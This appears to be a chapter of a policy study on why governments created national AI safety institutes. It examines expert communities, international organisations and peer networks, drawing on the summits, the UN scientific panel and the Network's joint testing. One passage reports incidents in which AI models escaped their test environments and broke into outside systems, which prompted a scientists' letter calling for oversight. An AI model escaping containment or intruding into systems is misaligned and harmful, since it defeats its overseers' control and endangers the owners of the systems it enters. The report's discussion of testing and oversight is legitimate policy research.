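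Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic risks since at least the late 2010s, years before the Bletchley summit, but they took the idea of a dedicated institute from Britain and the United States. The possibility of a Chinese institute first surfaced publicly in June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher based in the United States, raised it in his comments, and several Chinese panellists responded warmly. In July the party leadership included a system for supervising AI safety among its goals for the next five years. Rival groups then set up institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, apparently hoping to become the national body. Zeng showed an audience at the United Nations a slide about a Chinese "network" for AI safety. The association launched in February 2025, alongside the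 Paris summit.

Singer and colleagues concluded that the experts and the party leadership had different motives. The experts seemed afraid of catastrophe and wanted common international standards. The leadership probably backed the experts mainly because it wanted China to take part in international discussions of AI, while its priority at home remained economic growth.

The association's design fits this account. By June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. It used a telephone number and address at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its name also varied by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Several member institutions test models, but the association did not. Fu wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not establish which department had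 given it. They thought the National Development and Reform Commission, which steers the Chinese economy, was one possibility.

Its members already had some foreign contacts. The British institute had approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy on attacking models to find their weaknesses. Contact with the Americans was harder, partly because the US government had put the Academy on a trade restriction list.

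Much of Haas's chain is visible here. The experts held their beliefs years before the association existed, had access to the leadership, and had close ties to scientists abroad. But the party accepted a body that could speak for China at international meetings without giving it the job of testing Chinese models, so the experts got only part of what a believer in catastrophic risk would want. Singer and colleagues saw signs of wider influence in the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, whose official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. They treated this as suggestive rather than as proof, which seems right, since Chinese officials had other reasons to worry about AI after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model that January.

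Singer and colleagues also took the association as evidence that ideas can spread between political systems without formal international institutions. That is fair if "institutions" means organisations, but governments still organised the summits involved. Chinese officials met the new institutes' founders at one summit, and the experts launched the association alongside another.

### Do the experts agree enough to form a community?

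AI researchers disagree about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe. This is a problem for the theory, because Haas wrote that when experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the question. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) described a perceived conflict between "AI safety" and "AI ethics", whose researchers focus on AI's present harms. They thought this conflict still affected how far people in the field could trust one another and work together, but warned against seeing only two hostile camps.

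Even people who helped to build these bodies disagree. In her article discussing China's association, Fu challenged Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She granted that open models might be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency made faults easier to find. Many of the leading developers of open models are Chinese, so her position also suited Chinese industry. It may be a sincere judgement about the evidence, but an interest group would have argued much the same.

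A defender of the theory can answer that a community does not need complete agreement. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited American arms-control experts with a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control, and found that they were several factions with common ground against their rivals. The common ground on AI could be quite small. Fu and Bengio could both accept that advanced models may become dangerous, that tests can reveal some of the danger, and that governments should be able to run those tests.

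Haas also required shared standards of evidence, and the field looks weaker on this criterion. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. The sample was very small and only one person coded it, but even his upper estimate put such checks in only about 28 per cent of papers. This is compatible with the existence of an epistemic community, because people can share a low standard. It might also help to explain their policy aim, since researchers who seldom check one another's results have good reason to want a public body that can check them.

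If there were several groups of AI experts in 2023, the reply leaves unexplained why ministers listened to this one.

### Did politicians choose the experts who suited them?

A cynical answer is that ministers picked the experts whose advice they already wanted to follow. Haas accepted that this happens, and that leaders may ask for advice to justify a policy they have chosen and blame the advisers if it fails. Rishi Sunak's government wanted Britain to lead the world in some field, so experts who thought the world needed a centre for testing AI were useful to it. Yao and Xue were similarly useful to Chinese leaders who wanted a seat at international meetings.

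Haas replied that experts whom politicians call in for their own purposes may still move policy in directions that nobody in office intended. The best evidence of this in Britain is that the Labour government kept the institute after Sunak's party lost power in 2024, and later promised it more money. Its usefulness to Sunak cannot explain that. The American institute also survived a change of government, even though the new administration was more hostile to its work. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", yet his administration kept the institute and many of its functions under a new name.

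Haas would predict that both bodies would survive, because he thought experts' influence lasts once they have posts and institutions. But both governments removed "safety" from the bodies' names. Officials can keep a useful testing team without sharing its founders' fears, and civil services are slow to close organisations anyway.

The wider record is also mixed. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, looked at an AI policy roadmap by a group of American senators. Most of it concerned innovation, but a section on guarding against risks persuaded him that the safety community had some political influence, though how much was unclear. Haas had similarly found that older studies of American science policy credited scientists with slight and passing effects at best.

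### A close-knit field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) had no doubt that an AI safety community existed. They argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one, drawn together by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and by longtermism, the view that the distant future matters greatly in moral decisions. They studied four ways members form and pass on ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Funding also helped, including grants that a fund connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave to many of the organisations involved in 2022. The exchange soon went bankrupt, but the community carried on, with members in companies, universities and policy organisations.

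This definition is looser than Haas's, since it rests on shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Still, such a community would explain much of how similar advice reached different governments. A student who learned about AI risk on a forum in California could later work in a British ministry with a colleague who had read the same posts.

The same closeness may make the advice worse. At a workshop described by Stanford Ethics in Society, Ahmed said that shared ideology had made the field enviably good at recruiting people and spreading information. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it also risked shutting out people who did not belong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* complained that researchers worried about existential risk had built an intellectual world outside academia and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

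Uniform thinking among experts does not count against the claim that they spread the model, because Haas was interested in influence and said that a community's consensus need not be true. But it does make agreement between governments weaker evidence in the model's favour. Suppose advisers in five capitals all recommend a testing institute. Their agreement gives a sixth government five reasons to take the idea seriously if they reached that view separately, but little more than one if they all belong to the same small circle.

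### Adopters without the belief

France and India are the hardest cases for the theory to explain. Singer and colleagues noted that neither government mentioned the possibility that people might find advanced AI hard to control when it announced its body in January 2025. If a shared fear of catastrophe had led countries to adopt the model, the two announcements should have reflected that fear.

A defender of the theory could say that experts were necessary only at the beginning, and that later governments copied a familiar institution. Haas described a possible precedent, in which 118 governments set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982. He linked this to the frequent imitation of Western models in newly independent states, and did not claim that each government had its own group of convinced ecologists. The theory would then explain the bodies in Britain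 and perhaps the United States, and the content of the Chinese experts' proposals, while emulation would explain most of the later adopters.

A fair test would begin with the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration. For each one, a researcher could check whether scientists who had signed the extinction statement or joined the dialogues had access to ministers before the government decided whether to set up a safety body. The view would be hard to defend if countries without such scientists had set up bodies as often as countries with them, or if many governments had done nothing even though such scientists had access to ministers. British cabinet papers could matter just as much. If they contained a plan for a permanent testing institute from before Hogarth's appointment, then he and his colleagues carried out an idea the government already had.

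## The case for international organisations

France and India did not mention a loss of control over AI when they announced their AI safety bodies, so they may have taken the idea from somewhere other than the scientists worried about that risk. Permanent international organisations, such as the OECD and UNESCO, may persuade governments that a modern state ought to have such a body. Governments would then create one whether or not they had much use for it at home.

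### UNESCO and the spread of science councils

The best-known study of this process is about science policy. In the decades after the Second World War, governments in every region set up offices, usually councils or ministries, to coordinate scientific research. Most scholars assumed that states created these offices because they needed them. Finnemore (1993), in *International organizations as teachers of norms*, compared the pattern of adoption with measures of need, such as the number of working scientists, research spending, income per head and military spending. If need had driven adoption, countries should have set up their offices at roughly similar levels of these measures.

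She found no such correlation. The Congo created its national research council in 1963, when it reported only nine scientists in research jobs and spent 0.11 per cent of its economic output on research. Cameroon created its own office two years later, with eighty scientists.

Finnemore argued that UNESCO had taught governments to see coordinating science as part of a state's job. UNESCO's staff first surveyed member states' existing research councils and published the results in 1953. They then held regional conferences, including one for Latin America around 1960, when only Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had an office to coordinate science. They also began or completed missions to set up such offices in fifteen countries, including Iran, Kenya and Venezuela.

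In Lebanon, UNESCO officials helped to write the law that set up the new council. In 1961 one of them, Yvan de Hemptinne, proposed an elaborate three-tier structure, which his superiors made him simplify. A Lebanese commission wrote its own draft, and UNESCO combined the two texts in February 1962. De Hemptinne's version guaranteed the council at least 1 per cent of the state budget. UNESCO's director-general took a personal interest in the project because he thought it had great value as an example. Other governments had less help with their laws, but nearly all cited a UNESCO conference as the prompt.

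These citations are good evidence that UNESCO's conferences affected when governments acted, but weaker evidence about why, since a civil servant might cite a UN conference only to make a spending request look respectable. Finnemore worked in UNESCO's archives in Paris and acknowledged that this could bias her towards an explanation centred on UNESCO. She wrote that research in several national capitals would have been better but was not feasible.

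Her case is the closest precedent for AI safety bodies because it concerns the spread of a specialised state office rather than a law or a set of principles. Britain was also an early adopter in both cases; its Department of Scientific and Industrial Research dates from the First World War. The main difference is that testing a frontier model takes engineers, computing power and usually the developer's cooperation, whereas a research council can meet and hand out grants in a country with nine scientists.

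### Norms, templates, capacity and monitoring

An international organisation can spread national AI safety bodies in four ways. It can define a norm, which Finnemore described as a rule-like prescription that a community clearly perceives and that makes claims on its members' behaviour. For AI, the norm might be that every responsible government should be able to test advanced models. The organisation can also supply a template, such as UNESCO's draft law for Lebanon, so that officials don't have to design an office themselves. It can build capacity by providing money, experts or tools. Finally, it can monitor compliance, for instance by publishing a list of members that have kept their promises.

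The best-known texts that set norms are about AI in general. The OECD's 2019 AI principles encouraged governments to consider controlled environments for testing AI systems. Such an environment is closer to a regulatory sandbox, where a company tries out a product under supervision, than to a state laboratory. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation covered the ethics of AI. In 2024, the African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy that calls for an African charter on trustworthy AI, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*.

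The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has come closest to requiring countries to have a national AI institution. Its 2024 AI treaty obliges each party to create or designate an independent mechanism to oversee compliance. But a government can give this job to its data protection authority without hiring anyone who could test a frontier model. The treaty also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, an area on which the British institute spends much of its time. The treaty therefore sets a norm for supervising the use of AI, and a country could comply fully without having an AI safety body.

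The closest thing to a template was *AI Safety Institutes*, which Variengien and Martinet published on the OECD's website after the Seoul summit of May 2024. It set out three functions for these bodies: evaluating systems, doing basic research and exchanging information. It also suggested that institutes could agree on how much computing power a model must use before it needs evaluation. An official could have used it to outline a proposal. But Variengien and Martinet were not speaking for the OECD, and they drew on institutes that already existed.

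UNESCO's readiness assessment helps governments look for gaps in their laws, skills and infrastructure for AI. It resembles the survey of research councils in the 1950s, although it covers far more. An assessment could well spread AI safety bodies if the assessors recommended such a body to a government that trusted them.

According to recent OECD advice, however, countries with little regulatory capacity might do better to enforce existing rules than to create new institutions. This was one of seven lessons from a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, which the OECD held with the French development agency and the British foreign ministry for senior officials from twelve African countries. Other lessons were to train civil servants, share computing power and benchmarks across the region, and arrange regular exchanges between policymakers. None of the seven was to set up a state body for testing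 advanced AI.

The OECD was mainly discussing regulators, so its advice does not rule out a small testing institute. Still, Britain and France both had AI safety bodies and helped to pay for the workshop. If either had wanted the OECD to promote the model in Africa, the workshop was an easy opportunity. By contrast, UNESCO sent missions in the 1960s to help create science offices in countries with very few scientists. Kenya, which hosted the 2026 workshop, received one of those missions.

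Variengien and Martinet made more direct suggestions for poorer countries, such as lending them experts or sharing testing tools. Either would make an AI safety body cheaper to run, but a government that could borrow a foreign tester whenever it needed one might have less need for its own safety body.

Monitoring is the least developed of the four. The reports required by the Council of Europe's treaty cover only how parties carry out their duties under it. For the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, the OECD monitors developers rather than governments, by collecting companies' reports on how they follow it. An organisation can hardly check whether its members have AI safety bodies before it has asked them to create any.

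### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has concentrated on building its own institutions. In September 2024 its members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military matters. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

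The panel could in principle spread the idea of a national AI safety body widely, because 28 of its members come from countries without one. But its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it is much harder for members to tell governments to set up institutes than to tell them, as they already have, that hardly anyone can test frontier models.

In July 2026 the panel published its first findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It wrote that the institutions needed for independent assessment of AI's capabilities and risks "remain embryonic", and that most countries, including many advanced economies, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models. Policymakers also faced what the panel called an evidence dilemma, because they needed evidence before acting but might get it too late.

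This is a fairly strong argument for state testing capacity, and a minister could use it to seek funding for an institute. The panel was less encouraging about whether such institutions work. It counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary commitments, and found that few users of these instruments measured their effects. It also objected that standard measures of a country's capacity count investments, training programmes and institutions, but not whether people have acquired the skills they need. A government could therefore raise its score by opening an institute, whether or not the institute did any testing.

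The panel mentioned the Network of AI safety bodies only in a list of forums where governments, developers and scientists already talk to each other, alongside the AI summits, standards organisations and the OECD. The members thought each was "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and they called a UN platform one promising way to hold such talks continuously and with every country present. The UN created the panel, so its support for a UN role is not surprising, but its complaint about coverage is fair, since the Network had only ten founding members.

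The panel also plans shorter briefs, one of which may examine how well governance instruments work. If that brief covers AI safety bodies, it could give hesitant governments an outside judgement of how well those bodies have worked, which the early followers lacked. The first full report is expected in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, a few days after the panel published its findings. Donmez (2026) reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that it brought together more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries. The second session is due in New York in 2027.

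The organisers had also collected more than 1,500 written submissions. EIN Presswire reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments may therefore be more willing to set up an AI safety body if its supporters present it as a source of national skills. A body that trained officials and checked whether chatbots gave safe medical advice in local languages would meet that demand better than one that studied how a model might escape human control.

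Funding from international organisations could matter more than their recommendations. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told reporters in Geneva that a proposed UN fund for AI would go forward in the session that began in September, but that it was too early to discuss amounts. UNESCO's missions to Lebanon and elsewhere gave officials experts and a draft law as well as advice. A fund that paid testers' salaries in poorer countries could have a similar effect.

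Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, was one of the people who led a session in Geneva. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she proposed linking the national institutes' work to the UN's scientific panel, so that a wider range of countries could help decide what to measure and how. But she described the Network as an achievement of the AI summits, which is evidence for ties between governments rather than for international organisations.

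Others doubted that the UN could agree on much. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Baerbock herself said on stage that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". The UN also launched a commission of political leaders and company executives that week to widen access to AI, modelled on a broadband commission that the UN's telecommunications agency and UNESCO set up in 2010. Stokel-Walker thought the earlier commission showed the limits of voluntary efforts, since 2.2 billion people were still offline.

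### Did the recommendations come first?

If international organisations explain the spread of AI safety bodies, one of them should have recommended such a body before Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and its members should then have adopted them sooner than other countries.

The evidence that international organisations first had the idea for these institutes looks weak. Most accounts credit Britain, and the main OECD and UNESCO texts from before 2023 dealt with principles. These organisations published a great deal about AI in those years, so one of their expert groups may have proposed an institute earlier. But someone would also have to show that the proposal reached the officials who designed the British or American institute.

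But UNESCO would have failed this part of the test too. Britain had its research department some thirty years before UNESCO existed, and Finnemore's argument was that UNESCO persuaded many states to want a science council after a few had built their own. A late recommendation therefore counts against the claim that international organisations started the spread, but they could still have helped it along.

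The timing limits how much international organisations could have contributed to these adoptions. The Council of Europe adopted its treaty in May 2024, when five of the eleven AI safety bodies already existed or were about to open. The African Union's strategy and the Global Digital Compact came later that year. Ten of the eleven adoptions happened by the end of February 2025, and Australia announced its institute about seven months before the UN panel published its preliminary report, so the panel cannot have influenced any of these decisions.

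For the second part, the table compares how many members of each organisation have adopted an AI safety body, using the broad count of adopters. Almost every state belongs to the UN and UNESCO, so membership of them does not distinguish adopters from other states. Membership of the other organisations varies more. The Global Partnership on AI, launched in 2020 with a secretariat at the OECD, was a group of governments that brought experts together to work on AI policy. It became part of the OECD's work in 2024.

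| Group | Members | Adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of the Global Partnership on AI, 2020 (including the EU) | 15 | 10 |
| Countries that joined the Partnership later, up to the end of 2022 | 14 | 0 |
| OECD | 38 | 7 |
| Council of Europe | 46 | 2 |
| African Union | 55 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the Partnership's founders now have an AI safety body, and China is the only adopter that was not a founder. At first sight, this strongly suggests that international organisations influence adoption. In France, a possible route for that influence is Inria, which hosted one of the Partnership's expert centres and later became part of INESIA, though the government would probably have included such a central institute anyway.

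The countries that joined the Partnership later help test whether membership led governments to set up safety bodies. All fourteen had belonged for about a year or more when Britain acted, so the Partnership's meetings and experts should have had some effect on them too. None has clearly set up a body. Eight belong to the EU and may have relied on the AI Office, but that doesn't explain Argentina, Brazil, Israel, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye. The most likely explanation is that the founders were governments with an early interest in AI, which led them both to start the Partnership and to set up institutes. With so few countries, though, the comparison can't rule out a small effect of membership.

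### A model that governments had already made

Sceptics can therefore argue that international organisations merely wrote down what governments had already done, and that the list of eleven adopters would look much the same if these organisations had done nothing. On this reading, Britain and a few allies built the institutes, and the summits made them known. People writing for the OECD or the UN only later described the institutes' functions, listed them among other venues and suggested ways to improve them.

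Supporters can reply that sceptics focus on the first adopters, which were mostly rich states with their own experts and didn't need to be taught. UNESCO made a difference in countries such as Lebanon, where the government was interested in science but had little experience of organising it. International organisations might similarly influence AI safety bodies in poorer countries that adopt them later.

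The reply is difficult to test because there are hardly any such adopters so far. India is the best case. Its income per head is much lower than any other adopter's, and it led the Global Partnership in 2024, shortly before it announced its institute. But Mohanty and Bharadwaj's 2024 argument for an Indian institute was based on markets and summits, not on the advice of any organisation. India had also been in direct contact with other governments at every summit since Bletchley.

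African countries show that ideas about AI policy can reach poorer governments without leading them to create an AI safety body. About sixteen of them had adopted a national AI strategy by April 2026, according to the OECD list, yet none is known to have such a body. Writing a strategy takes few resources. If the OECD's advice in Nairobi is typical, international organisations are also telling these governments that a new institution can wait.

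The reply is best treated as a prediction. It would gain strong support if the UN, the African Union or a development bank recommended AI safety bodies and offered money for them, and several governments then created one within a few years. Laws that cited the recommendation, as the science laws cited UNESCO's conferences, would strengthen it further. If poorer countries set up bodies only after agreements with Britain, the United States or China, the sceptics would have been right.

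### The scientists' call for an international body

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries signed a letter calling for an international body to oversee standards for containing advanced AI systems that can carry out cyber-attacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents, which the scientists thought should eventually become public. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun.

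The letter followed several incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. The signatories wanted developers to isolate such models from external networks at first, under independent oversight. They did not think voluntary commitments were enough, although six American companies had just signed some at the White House. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they also conceded that ordinary security practice would have prevented some of the incidents.

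This concession is close to the view of LeCun, who did not sign. CNA reported that he regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures rather than signs of an existential risk. The two sides draw different conclusions from similar facts, since a badly built test environment may be a reason to hire better engineers or to bring in an inspector. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the European Commission, had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. Governments that agree with her will see little need for a new organisation.

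The scientists asked mostly for monitoring of AI developers, not for tracking which states had AI safety bodies. Their proposal is therefore no evidence that an international organisation has spread the model, but it shows that many experts do not expect national bodies to be enough, even in the countries that have them. The new organisation would also have competitors, including the UN's own institutions and the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has promoted.

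If governments did create an international inspectorate, it could lead to more national AI safety bodies or fewer. The inspectorate would need people who could check a developer's account of an incident, and it would most obviously find them in national bodies. But very few countries have companies that train frontier models, so the inspectorate could do most of its work with the help of the American and Chinese governments. A minister elsewhere might then decide that her country didn't need to pay for its own institute.

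## The case for peer networks of governments

Well before the UN's scientific panel existed, ministers and officials were discussing AI testing with each other directly. When Britain launched its institute on 2 November 2023, it had already agreed to work with the American institute and with the government of Singapore. According to the peer-network explanation, governments set up AI safety bodies mainly because of ties like these, in which other governments had such a body, expected them to have one or offered to help with one.

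### How direct ties can produce a new body

A summit gives officials a deadline. Suppose a technology ministry has wanted a testing institute for a year, but the finance ministry hasn't decided whether to fund it. Once the prime minister is due to speak at an international meeting on AI safety, the technology ministry can ask for an answer by that date. The pressure should be greatest on the host government, which would be embarrassed to invite two dozen others to discuss AI testing if it had nobody doing any itself.

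Joint work also requires a counterpart. If the British institute proposes to test a model with another country, somebody there has to choose the questions, run the model and vouch for the results. A government with nobody to do this has a reason to create a body or give the job to an existing one.

Bilateral agreements can make a new safety body cheaper, because a partner shares its methods and software and perhaps lends staff. A government that stays out can also lose status. If its neighbours are agreeing on how to test AI and it has nobody to send to the talks, it may worry that they will decide without it.

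These mechanisms would not all have the same effect. A deadline mostly affects when a government decides, and a government can meet a partner's need for a counterpart by renaming an office. Cheaper set-up and the fear of exclusion are more likely to lead a reluctant government to create a safety body.

### What governments promised at the summits

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU included "relevant public sector capability" in a list of things to develop. On the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park, leaders of ten of those countries and the EU met the main AI companies and made more specific plans. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), these governments planned to invest in public capability for testing AI, "depending on their circumstances". They also planned to explore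 secondments and to share test results, where this was safe, with countries where a model would be in use. Britain offered to help other countries build their own capability.

In Seoul in May 2024, the same eleven also signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. They praised work to create or expand state-backed institutions, including AI safety institutes, and shared an ambition to link them in a network. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that countries joining the collaboration would create similar institutes, but the statement does not require this. The broader Seoul Declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, was looser still. Its signatories supported efforts to create safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions", so a government could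 comply by funding a research grant.

In the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, claimed credit for Britain, saying other nations had followed its "call to arms" by establishing their own institutes. The government named the United States, Japan and Singapore as examples, but the United States is a poor one because it announced its institute in the same week as Britain.

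Safety bodies mattered less in the official business of the next two summits. The Paris declaration of February 2025, which Britain and the United States refused to sign, commended the earlier summits' work on safety. Members of the Network planned to meet at the New Delhi summit a year later to compare what they had learned.

| Summit | What governments said or planned on safety bodies | Adopters that announced a body in the same month or a month either side |
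|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Ten countries and the EU planned to invest in public testing capability | UK, US, Japan |
| Seoul, May 2024 | The same eleven praised new institutes and proposed a network | Canada, Singapore, South Korea |
| Paris, February 2025 | Praise for the earlier summits' work on safety | France, India, China |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A meeting of the Network | None |

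Nine of the eleven adopters are in the last column. The three-month periods around the summits make up 12 of the 30 months from October 2023 to March 2026, so random timing would have put only four or five there. All four hosts also set up a body. Britain, South Korea and France announced theirs at their own summit or shortly before it, and India announced its body a year before its summit. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggested that France might name an institute at the Paris summit, as South Korea had done in Seoul. France did so a few days before the summit.

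This strongly supports the deadline mechanism. It supports less strongly the claim that summits led governments to set up safety bodies they otherwise wouldn't have, because a government that volunteers to host a meeting on AI probably already cares about the subject.

### Britain's agreements with the United States, Singapore and Canada

Singapore offers the best evidence of a bilateral tie coming before a safety body. In November 2023, the British institute and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority formed a partnership to build tools and skills for evaluating frontier models. Six months later, Singapore's government gave the safety role to the Digital Trust Centre, a university centre that the authority had helped to fund. Singapore seems to have gained a partner abroad first and then picked a counterpart to it. But the centre already existed, and Singapore's minister had said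 on the day of the agreement that governments should be able to test frontier models, so the partnership may only have led Singapore to formalise an existing intention.

The agreement with the United States had a different function. In April 2024, the two governments formally agreed to develop tests together, mainly by sharing what their institutes produced. Both had already announced their institutes by then, so the agreement could have improved the institutes' work but could not have led to their creation.

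Canada falls somewhere in between. CSIS recorded British partnerships on AI safety with Canada and France before either country had opened its institute. Even earlier, in May 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed the Canadian institute among those with which the United States had already announced work, six months before it opened. Canada had promised the institute in April, so the tie with Washington can't be shown to have produced the promise. But it may have made the promise harder to drop, because cancelling a plan that allies have publicly announced takes more explaining than quietly cancelling one at home.

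### How the Network admits members and works

Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, announced plans for the Network at the Seoul summit. Its ten founding members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. These were Kenya and all the present adopters except India and China. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, and CSIS traced Kenya's membership to a September announcement by Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state.

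Governments did not need a national institute to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Such a requirement could have put strong pressure on them to create one. In the Network's *Mission Statement* (2024), the founders described themselves as institutes "and government mandated offices", a phrase broad enough to include a ministry's AI unit. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) found no formal procedure for deciding who could join or how members would make decisions, and regarded the Network as a gathering of organisations rather than an organisation itself.

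They proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with an established institute would be core members with votes, countries just beginning work on safety would be associates without votes, and companies, universities and international organisations could observe. Australia and Kenya in fact joined with the same status as Britain. Under the proposal, they would probably have started as associates, and the prospect of a vote would have given both a reason to build an institute.

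The members agreed to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and on including other countries. They had no substantial shared budget, and much of the work has been done at meetings held alongside other events. They met in San Diego in December 2025 during NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and in Seoul in July 2026 around another large AI research conference.

### The joint tests

Members have published three joint testing exercises, and the designs show how much a government could contribute without an institute of its own.

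The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. They tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general academic knowledge, on its use of several languages, and on "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model given a document to work from makes up things that are not in it. The main lesson for institutes that hoped to rely on each other's results was that small differences in how testers set up the same test could change the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024).

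The next exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the language part, in which nine members, all except the United States, checked whether a model's safeguards held in ten languages. They also compared human annotators with an AI model as judges of the answers. The choice matters to a small institute because human annotators are slow and expensive, but a model that judges badly in a given language could make weak safeguards look sound. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, so another member could take part by supplying people who knew a language, even if it had no engineers able to run the model.

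In July 2025 the same nine members tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one part of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other with cyber-attacks. The languages included Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu, although India is not a member. Testers noticed that agents could struggle with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them.

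The Singaporean and South Korean institutes followed this up with their own joint evaluation. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as handling the paperwork for a new employee, and looked for five kinds of leak. In one kind, an agent failed to recognise that something, such as a password, was sensitive. The two institutes also wanted to learn from each other's experience. Their collaboration fits the peer-network explanation, because a contact made through the Network led to new work that no central office had ordered.

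Since then the joint tests seem to have stopped, or at least their publication has. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of each member's role in the tests, found none after July 2025.

### The new name and the February 2026 consensus

The members met in San Diego in the first week of December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute announced it on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the Network's coordinator.

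That reason does not explain why "safety" had to be dropped. A likelier one is that Britain and the United States, the two leading members, had both removed the word from their own institutes' names earlier that year, so the old title no longer fitted them. NIST has since taken "safety" out of the name of its industry group too, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. American officials would have found it awkward to stay in an international body that kept the word. The United States did stay, but no member has publicly confirmed this explanation.

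On 13 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, the Network published its points of agreement on automated evaluations, which are tests that software can run and score. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should check the results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain the results are. They should report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to people outside the field. They should also consider language and culture, because safeguards may work differently from one language or culture to another.

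Finally, a test should match its purpose. Testers who want to know the most a model could do should try hard to draw out its best performance, which specialists call elicitation, while those who want to know what ordinary users will encounter should test it under ordinary conditions. A report that mixed up the two could make a model look much safer or more dangerous than it is.

A careful laboratory would do most of this anyway. Members had not agreed on the harder questions: whether a test should always rest on a theory of how a capability could lead to harm, which tests to put first when money is short, and how much to reveal about methods that might help an attacker. They also didn't know how best to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, or how flexible a standard report form should be.

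Some of the content came from the Network's most powerful member. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the efforts of NIST's own centre, including draft guidance on automated tests. NIST has an obvious interest in saying this, but the Network's first full guidance document, which members completed in July 2026, also builds on a NIST publication.

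By then smaller members were contributing too. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers by three of them on the questions left open in February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about matters such as biological weapons data and ways around safeguards. The French body, INESIA, advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test could change, and to try a cheap test before paying for a thorough one. An official setting up a small institute would find that advice more useful than most of the Network's statements.

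### Did governments join because they already meant to act?

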